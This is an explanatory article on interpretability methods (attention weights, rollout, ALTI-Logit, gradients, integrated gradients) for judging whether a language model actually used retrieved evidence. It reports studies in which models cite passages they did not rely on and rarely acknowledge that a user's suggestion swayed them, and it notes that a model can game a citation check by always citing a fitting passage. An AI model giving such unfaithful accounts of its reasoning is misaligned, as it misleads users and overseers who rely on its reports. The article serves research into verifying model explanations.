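# Measuring what evidence a language model actually used: attention, gradients, ablation, patching and input edits

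## What it means for a model to use a piece of evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and computing again. In many products, a search system finds passages relevant to a user's question and places them in the prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who relies on such an answer, or oversees the system that wrote it, has reason to want to know which passages it came from.

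Researchers measure how much a model used a piece of evidence in several ways. They read attention weights, compute gradients, delete passages or parts of the model and see how the output changes, copy internal states from one run into another, or rewrite the evidence. The results often disagree. Some of the disagreement is technical, but much of it arises because "the model used this passage" can mean several things, and the methods do not all measure the same one.

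Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. A search returns five passages, one of which contains the sentence "The tower opened to visitors in May 1889." The model answers "1889" and cites that passage. The answer is correct and the passage supports it. But the date also appears often in the model's training data, and the model would probably have written "1889" without any passages in the prompt.

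As Abbas, Zia and Windridge argue in *Cited but Unused* (2026), anyone who reads a citation takes it to mean two things: the passage backs up the answer, and the answer came from the passage. When they altered dates and figures in the retrieved passages, six open models held to the original value in between 1.2% and 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. Adding the model's own account of what it did gives three questions about the Eiffel Tower answer:

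- Does the passage support the answer?
- Did the model use the passage?
- Does the model report that it used the passage?

A source (a passage, a sentence or a shorter span of the input) supports a claim if the claim follows from its content. A reader can check this by comparing the source with the answer, without access to the model. A model uses a piece of information if it bases its output on that information. Comparing the texts cannot establish use, because the model could have produced the same answer from memory. A model may also report what it used, through a citation, a phrase such as "according to the encyclopedia", or a line in its written reasoning. That report is itself output, and it can be true or false about use whether or not the source supports the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) named support "corroborative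 attribution" and use "contributive attribution", after two research communities had each been calling their own notion simply "attribution".

Whether a model used a piece of evidence matters even when its answer is right and the evidence supports it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the Model Use That?* that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is an independent second opinion only if the model would have given that answer anyway. If the model gives the answer only because the user suggested it, the agreement adds no evidence, and the user cannot tell which happened from the answer alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured whether a suggestion influenced the answer separately from whether the model acknowledged that influence. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion in the prompt and at most once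 in four attempts without it. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its acknowledgments of a suggestion were very weak evidence that it had influenced the answer.

### From tokens to an answer

The measures refer to parts of the transformer, an architecture that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes component by component. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so every position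 in the text has a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ (the weights add up to one) and then adds to the stream

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix whose entries training has fixed. The weight determines how much comes across from position $j$, and the matrix determines what comes across. MLP layers, or feedforward layers, work on one position at a time. Each neuron in them responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds a vector of its own. This has led researchers to liken the layers to a lookup table, with patterns as the keys.

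After the last layer, a further matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Since every component contributed by addition, the logits split into a sum (setting aside a rescaling step):

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})\, W_U .$$

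Here $x_n$ is the vector of the last token before any layer has acted on it. The sum gives only each component's direct contribution. A head can also matter by changing what later components compute, but the sum counts that influence as part of the later components' contributions.

Much of the research measures the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. If "1889" (treated as a single token) has a logit of 14 and "1887", the year construction began, has a logit of 11, the difference is 3, and softmax makes "1889" about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as "1887". A passage full of dates may raise the logit of every year, which helps explain why the model wrote a year but hardly explains why it chose "1889". The difference is a more specific measure than a single logit because anything that raises both candidates' logits equally cancels out.

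A model's answer can draw on context knowledge, which is information in the prompt, or on memory, which is information stored in the weights during training. The two are not fully separate, because the model uses those same weights to process the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that models reasoned worse over documents when fictitious names replaced familiar ones, but their wrong answers were rarely the ones that had been true of the original names. Memory had affected how the models handled the text without supplying the answer. A measure that classifies every output as either "from context" or "from memory" cannot describe such a case.

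### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attribution methods and citations offer explanations of a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. An explanation can be either without being the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

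Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgments of an explanation's quality. They also rule out comparison with human-labelled correct explanations, partly because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes.

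Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input. They ask researchers to judge how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Six years later, there is still no agreed scale for this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

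In the Eiffel Tower case, the citation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the passage helped produce the answer. If the model answered from memory and then attached a passage that fits, the citation is a post-rationalization.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemologists have faced the same problem with people. In an example from Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, two students, Anna and Barry, both expect an A, and both have done well enough in their papers and exams to have equally strong evidence for it. Anna expects the A because of that evidence, while Barry expects it because he hopes it is true. Only Anna's belief stands in what epistemologists call the basing relation to the evidence, meaning that the evidence is a reason for which she holds the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out the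 main theories of this relation, along with some hybrids. The main theories correspond fairly well to ways of measuring a language model.

On a causal theory, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. "The right way" is hard to define. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds their leg and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia is one cause of that belief but not evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and such chains could easily occur in language models. A passage that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 might raise the logit of "1889" merely because its mentions of Paris and ironwork trigger recall of the date from memory. The passage would then raise the logit even with the sentence about 1889 deleted. A causal theorist should therefore want measurements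 that follow the route inside the model, such as activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal state with its value from a run on a different input. One repair to the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kevin McCain, is to say that a belief rests only on its direct causes. This excludes seeing Sylvia, but it would be hard to apply to a transformer, where a passage normally affects the answer through many intermediate steps.

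Under a counterfactual theory, whether a reason was used depends on what would have happened without it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a simple version, called the dispositional account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. The corresponding test for a model is ablation, which removes a passage and checks whether the answer changes. This version fails when causes are redundant. Someone with two good reasons, each sufficient for the belief, would keep the belief after losing either one, so the test would count neither as a basis. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same problem in neural network research, where most causal methods assume a counterfactual account of causation.

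On Marshall Swain's more elaborate theory, a belief is based on the reasons that caused it and also on any reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent. Joseph Tolliver showed with a pendulum example that this counts too many reasons. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. If the measurement had been missing and the student had somehow still held both beliefs, the belief about the period would have caused the belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore makes the period a basis for the length, although the student inferred the period from the length. An experimenter who removes everything except one passage and finds that the model still answers "1889" could make a similar mistake by concluding that the model used that passage when it had the full input.

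According to doxastic theories, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one for holding it. The corresponding measurement is to ask the model what it relied on. Doxastic and causal theories differ most sharply on Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer, which *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) retells. A client is accused of eight grisly crimes, and the evidence indicates guilt of the first seven. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards and believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence, finds a complicated argument that the client did not commit the eighth crime, and sees that it is sound. But feelings about the case run so high that the argument could never have produced that belief, which the cards alone sustain.

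Lehrer meant the case as an objection to causal theories, since the lawyer's belief seems to be justified by an argument that did not cause it. Alvin Goldman replied that the belief is not justified if the lawyer holds it solely because of the cards. Anyone who agrees with Goldman can use the case against doxastic theories, which would count the argument as a basis for the belief merely because the lawyer endorses it. The dispute is still open. Bondy and Carter argue in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that the lawyer does infer innocence from the evidence, though they allow that the result may fall short of knowledge.

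A model that answers from memory and then cites a sound passage closely resembles the lawyer, with memory in place of the cards. Robert Audi observed that if the cards had come out the other way, the lawyer would have believed the opposite, regardless of the good argument. For someone overseeing the model, this seems to matter more than whether the lawyer's belief is justified. An overseer who reads a citation wants to know whether a different passage would have led to a different answer, and the model's sincere endorsement of the passage, if a model can have such a thing, doesn't settle that.

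This analogy is imperfect, since basing relates a reason to a belief and a model's output need not express a belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) attributes the dispute over whether these systems have humanlike cognitive capacities to deep disagreements about language and cognition. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) still applies the vocabulary of basing to language models, but defines it functionally. It counts an explanation as grounded if the mechanism the explanation names matches the observable changes, and it assumes nothing about inner experience.

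Even those terms leave out the difference between a reason why someone has a belief and that person's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts people who have reasons for their beliefs with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but it is not her reason for them. With people, the distinction depends on their own point of view. There is no agreed way to draw it for a network, in which the wording of the prompt, the order of the passages and the date itself all enter as numbers. Asking the model only yields more output from the same process. The abstract of an ICML talk, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, similarly objects that research on faithfulness treats reasoning almost entirely as input-output behaviour, though it also warns that the philosophical tradition may overintellectualize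 inference. A network is easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can run it again from the same starting point with a single item changed, which nobody could do with the lawyer.

### Five relations that pass for use

Leaving beliefs aside, at least five relations between a piece of information and an output can be taken for evidence use.

Information may be present in a model's internal states without being used. The standard test for its presence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the information from those states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the usual caution that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times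 the rate of chance.

A later component may also read the information, meaning its output depends on it. For example, an attention head that puts heavy weight on the token "1889" reads from that position. Later layers may still not use the head's output, or may cancel it.

The output may depend on the information, so that removing or altering the information would change the output. Or the information may be enough to produce the output on its own. Korcz illustrates the difference with a timer that switches a lamp on at seven while a person stands by who would have switched it on if the timer had failed. The person would have been enough to light the lamp but did nothing. Similarly, a model can take an answer from a passage when its memory would have been enough, or from memory when the passage would have been enough.

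Finally, an internal state may be a mediator, meaning that it carries the effect of something earlier. If we replace the whole residual stream at the final position with its value from another run, the model will predict the next token from that other run, because everything that affects the prediction passes through that point. This shows that the answer passed through that state, but not whether it came from the passage or the weights. Nor can we find the source by tracing each step back to the one before, because the end of a causal chain may not depend on its beginning. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducks, yet he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects such failures to be the normal case in neural networks, except where all the information has to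 pass through a single bottleneck.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) separated several of these relations in one small system. They trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Probes could recover the nesting depth and the distance between matching brackets, and the attention pattern showed which open bracket had to be closed next. Deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. Copying in the internal state from a clean run restored the right answer completely when done after the second layer's attention step, but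 hardly at all when done before it.

In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the directions for depth and distance help compute where the second layer's attention goes. Depth had looked like a clear case of information that is present but unused, because deleting these directions from the residual stream leaves the answer intact. These are tiny models on a task that depends on finding one matching token, and the relations will be harder to separate in a large model with thousands of words of context.

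### Five tests for a measure

Each method produces an attribution score, the share of an output that it assigns to a source or component. We can compare these scores using five tests that follow from the difficulties above, without assuming that any one score is the true measure of use.

1. Is the measure causal? A causal measure comes from changing something and recording what follows. A probe's accuracy comes from an undisturbed run, and it would be the same if the information did no work.
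2. Does it concern the source's content? A passage can affect an answer through its topic, its length, its position or its mere presence. To show that the model used the date, a measure has to respond to the date.
3. Does it survive redundancy? When the passage and memory would each have produced "1889", a measure may give both a score near zero, or give full marks to one that stood idle.
4. Does it keep inputs normal? A deleted paragraph or a blanked component can put the model in a state unlike any it meets in ordinary operation, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call these off-distribution inputs. Even a fluent edit can stand out: with altered passages, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the altered value, stated the original one as well and objected to the source in about a quarter of the records.
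5. Can it be gamed? Developers train models towards whatever they score. A model can pass a check for support by citing a fitting passage every time, whatever it relied on, and a measure that works on today's models may stop working once training has rewarded a good score on it.

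## Attention weights

A model computes attention weights on every run, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. To score a passage, a researcher adds up the weights on its tokens from the position where the model writes the answer, usually averaged over many heads. If the Eiffel Tower passage gets 40% of the attention, that does not mean 40% of the answer came from it, even though the weights are never negative and add up to one, like shares of a whole. A weight has an exact but much narrower meaning inside a single head, where it multiplies a token's value vector before the head adds the vectors together.

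### One head, step by step

At position $i$, a head multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

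Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a token whose score is 2.2 higher than another's gets about nine times the weight.

A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, and a fourth, $W_O$, maps the result back into the residual stream. Their product is the matrix $W_{OV}$ introduced earlier. We write $f(x_j)$ for $x_j W_{OV}$, the value vector after $W_O$ is applied. The head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

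The weights and the value vectors come from different matrices, so a large weight can be applied to a value vector that is close to zero. Suppose a head at the final position attends to just two tokens, the prompt's opening marker and the date "1889", with scores of 2.2 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two entries instead of hundreds or thousands.

| Token | Weight | Value vector $f(x)$ | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
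|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| "1889" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The head gave the marker nine times as much attention weight as the date, but the date contributed more than five times as much as the marker to what the head wrote into the residual stream, so a heat map of the weights would highlight the wrong token.

### Attention sinks and the length of value vectors

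Real models routinely produce this pattern. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer. That token, which Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink, is normally a marker with no meaning of its own.

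The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a tiny value vector is a harmless place for it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token becomes the sink. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, however, the sink moves between passes and is often a blank or white space. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink has the smallest norm (length) in these models too.

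Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. They applied this measure to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Other researchers had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token between paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. By the new measure, the separator contributed little. Across nearly 35 million cases, its weight and the length of its value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through their value vectors. More common words tended to have shorter vectors, while the weights showed almost no such trend.

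The norm corrects the ranking in the two-token example, but it ignores direction. Suppose the direction that separates "1889" from "1887" in the logits is (4, −3). The date's weighted vector then changes the logit difference by $0.3 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$, because it raises both years equally. The marker's changes it by 0.36, so the marker ranks first again. Sinks may also hold more information than their small norms suggest. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent arguments that the sink holds global information that affects what the model writes, as well as the common view that attending to the sink does nothing. Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights may therefore discard information the model uses.

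### From positions back to words

An attention weight at layer 20 applies to a position, but the vector at that position no longer represents a single word, because the previous nineteen layers have added information from earlier tokens. In "The tower opened to visitors in May 1889.", the vector at the full stop may well carry the date. A later head could then get the date from the full stop while giving "1889" no weight.

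In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They then blanked out one token at a time, ranked the tokens by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. The raw weights agreed with the ranking fairly well in the first layer but hardly at all in later layers.

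Their repair, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W_{\text{att}}$ and mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

Multiplying the matrices sums over every path from an input token to the final position. Suppose the full stop puts weight 0.8 on "1889" in layer 1, the final position puts weight 0.6 on the full stop in layer 2, and no other position attends to "1889". Rollout then gives "1889" a score of $(0.5 \times 0.6)(0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.12$, even though the final position never attends to it directly.

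| Rank correlation with the blank-out scores | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout's gain over raw attention shrank on a larger model. With DistilBERT on film reviews, rollout's last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention, and both are close to zero. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only against scores computed from the network itself, never on a benchmark that independently identifies the relevant words.

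Rollout also assumes that half of every vector comes from attention and half from the residual stream, whatever the real proportions. It ignores the value vectors, so a sink gets full credit, and it ignores the MLP layers. Abnar and Zuidema used a model in which every position can attend to the whole text. They warned that in a left-to-right model, the kind used in chatbots, rollout will favour the first tokens unless it is corrected for how many positions can attend to them. Their variant, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could get through. It did about as well as rollout or better, but doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by sixteen.

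Later methods replace the weights with contributions computed from the vectors. ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), still multiplies matrices through the layers as rollout does. Its entries, however, depend on how close each weighted vector lies to the output of the whole attention block. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined ALTI with the splitting of the logits into a sum. Their ALTI-Logit score for the effect of input token $s$ on the logit of word $w$ is, leaving out biases and normalization,

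$$\Delta_w(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{h} a^{l,h}_{nj}\, x^{l-1}_j W^{l,h}_{OV}\Big) u_w \; m^{l-1}_{js}.$$

The term in brackets is what layer $l$ adds to the final position $n$ from position $j$. Multiplying it by $u_w$, the column of $W_U$ for word $w$, gives its effect on that word's logit. The last factor is the share of position $j$'s vector that ALTI attributes to token $s$. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. Subtracting the token's score for a rival word gives its contribution to the logit difference, which deals with the problem of direction.

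Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should decide the next one. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for instance, "report" calls for "has" rather than "have". Across several small models, ALTI-Logit ranked the deciding word higher than common gradient and deletion methods did. It did especially well when that word was far from the verb. In German–English translation, a simpler form of the score without the tracing step matched human word alignments with an error rate of 26.0, compared with 41.4 for norms and 48.6 for raw weights.

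These results show that the scores point to words a linguist or translator would choose, but the model may have used others. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences because the model could have inferred the verb's number from "many" or "most" as easily as from the noun. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to comparing explanations with human labels applies here.

MLP layers are a bigger problem for retrieved passages. ALTI-Logit reports their direct effect on the logits as a separate sum that belongs to no input token. If a passage's mention of Paris and ironwork triggers an MLP layer at the final position to recall the year 1889, the passage gets no credit. If an MLP layer recalls the date earlier, at the word "Tower", and an attention head then carries it forward, ALTI-Logit credits the tokens mixed into that position, although the date came from the model's weights. Ferrando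 and colleagues made no causal interventions and recommend using the method for debugging alongside other tools.

### The 2019 dispute

Most of these repairs came after a dispute over whether attention explains anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. The experiments used a recurrent network, an older design that passes a running state from word to word, and it read each text in both directions. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of the resulting vectors, and a classifier made its prediction from that sum.

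Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither was reliably true. The rank correlation between the weights and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Correlations with the effect of leaving out a word were similar or lower. Randomly shuffling each text's weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within a small margin. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

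One exception was that moving the attention changed the prediction when hospital notes showed that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to establish the diagnosis. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that handled each word separately, the correlations between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that mixing information between words caused much of the weak correlation.

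Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the input words, by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classification changed. For models that attend over sentences, in 84% to 90% of cases neither zeroing the top-weighted sentence's weight nor zeroing a random sentence's weight changed the classification. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences.

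They then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. If the weights measured importance, the decision should have changed after a few removals, but it often changed only after a large part of the text was gone. In ten of the sixteen models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the texts. In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

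Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but disputed the argument from alternative weights. One objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without the network that normally computes them, so no actual model had produced them. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if no other weights gave the same answer. They also rejected the premise that an explanation has to be the only one, since attention might offer one of several.

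They backed this up with experiments:

- Forcing all the weights to be equal hardly hurt accuracy on the two news tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these tasks could not settle the question, because the models did not need attention there.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. Such models existed, but their attention differed less than the weights Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
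- They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones.

The last experiment shows that learned weights pick out words that are useful for the task. It doesn't show that the original model's prediction depended on those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. But they were right that finding other weights that would have given the same output doesn't show that the actual ones didn't contribute to it, just as the bystander in Korcz's example doesn't show that the timer didn't switch on the lamp. The correlation results, which they didn't refute, are stronger evidence against treating weights as a measure of importance.

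Later work suggests that whether attention weights show what a model used depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that attention hardly affects performance when a model classifies a single text. When the task relates two texts, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, the weights did track importance. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that training adversaries did not produce different weights for question answering or inference between sentences. Answering from retrieved passages is more like these tasks than like classifying film reviews, which is mildly encouraging for attention. But large language models have hundreds of heads instead of one attention layer, and they mix information at every layer.

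### Raising attention on purpose

A more direct test is to raise attention to some tokens and see whether the model does better. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya did this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model retain context. They added a constant to each such token's score before the softmax, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B, two small open models.

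The expected benefit did not appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3B seemed to get worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects computation that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter because of what their internal states contain.

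The evidence for this is limited in places. Both LLaMA results use two random seeds, compared with ten for GPT-2. The only distance at which Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved was five tokens, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the sink may have absorbed the extra weight. The sink certainly affects their averages. Attention in LLaMA-1B appeared to jump to 3.7 times its short-range level at exactly 100 tokens because the token at that distance happened to be the first one.

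A second experiment supports Dangal and Shakya less than they say. They hid a fact among three similar ones and tested whether the models could retrieve the right name. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%, which they take as evidence that the fall of attention with distance does not predict retrieval. But attention falls more steeply in LLaMA-1B, the model that retrieved worse. Both models retrieved distant facts better than near ones while attention declined, which does support their claim, though the spacing between the facts changed as well.

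A null result for prepositions and commas does not apply to every attention link. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching transformers, blocking one link removed nearly all accuracy on distant pairs. Dangal and Shakya's experiment still shows that more attention to a class of tokens need not mean more influence, which undermines using average attention to score sources.

### What a weight establishes

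An attention weight shows how much a head read from a given position on a particular run. Attention weights can be evidence that the model didn't use a source. Attention is the only route by which one position in a transformer affects another, so if the weighted vectors from a passage were negligible in every head and layer, the passage could hardly have affected the answer. Few passages will meet this condition, because softmax gives every visible token some weight.

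A high attention weight on a source does not establish that the source affected the output, because the value vector may be close to zero or later layers may cancel the head's output. Even if the source did have an effect through that head, the head may not have been necessary. Another head could have supplied the same information, and other heads sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. Some methods make attention more informative by selecting particular heads, or by training a predictor to estimate the effect of deleting a source from the attention weights. These methods need some other measurement to choose the heads or train the predictor.

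Attention weights are also weak evidence of whether the model used a source's content. If someone changed "1889" to "1899" in the passage, a head that attends to years would probably put much the same weight on the new date. One model might then answer "1899" and another might still answer "1889" from memory, even though their attention heat maps were nearly identical.

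## Gradient attributions

Unlike attention weights, gradients are computed backwards from the output. Developers use them in training, where backpropagation works back through the network to find how fast the output would change with each weight. To score sources, a researcher runs backpropagation on a trained model to find how fast the output would change with each input token. One backward pass covers the whole prompt, however many passages it contains.

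### Three scores from one derivative

Let $F$ be the quantity to explain, such as the logit difference between "1889" and "1887". Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Researchers commonly compute three scores.

| Score | Formula | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \rVert$ | How fast could $F$ change if we nudged this token's vector? |
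| Gradient times input | $\nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$ | How fast would $F$ change if we scaled this token's vector up or down? |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$ | How much of the change in $F$ comes through this token as the whole input grows from a baseline $x'$? |

The gradient norm and gradient times input can give very different results for the same token. If the token's embedding is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the gradient norm is about 1.1, but gradient times input is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1 = 0$. Small changes to the embedding in some directions would change $F$ quickly, while scaling it slightly would have no effect to first order. Neither number is a share of $F$. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*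 that gradients explain the derivatives of a logit rather than the logit itself.

Integrated gradients address a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although the output would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along the way from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, which gives

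$$(2 - 0) \times \int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

Attention weights in transformers can saturate too. A weight $a$ changes with its own score at the rate $a(1 - a)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when it is 0.99. If a head attends almost entirely to "1889", hardly any gradient flows back through that weight, even though deleting the token would reduce the weight to zero. Some gradient still reaches the token through its value vector. The model's output probabilities saturate in the same way, which is another reason to compute gradients of logits instead.

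A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

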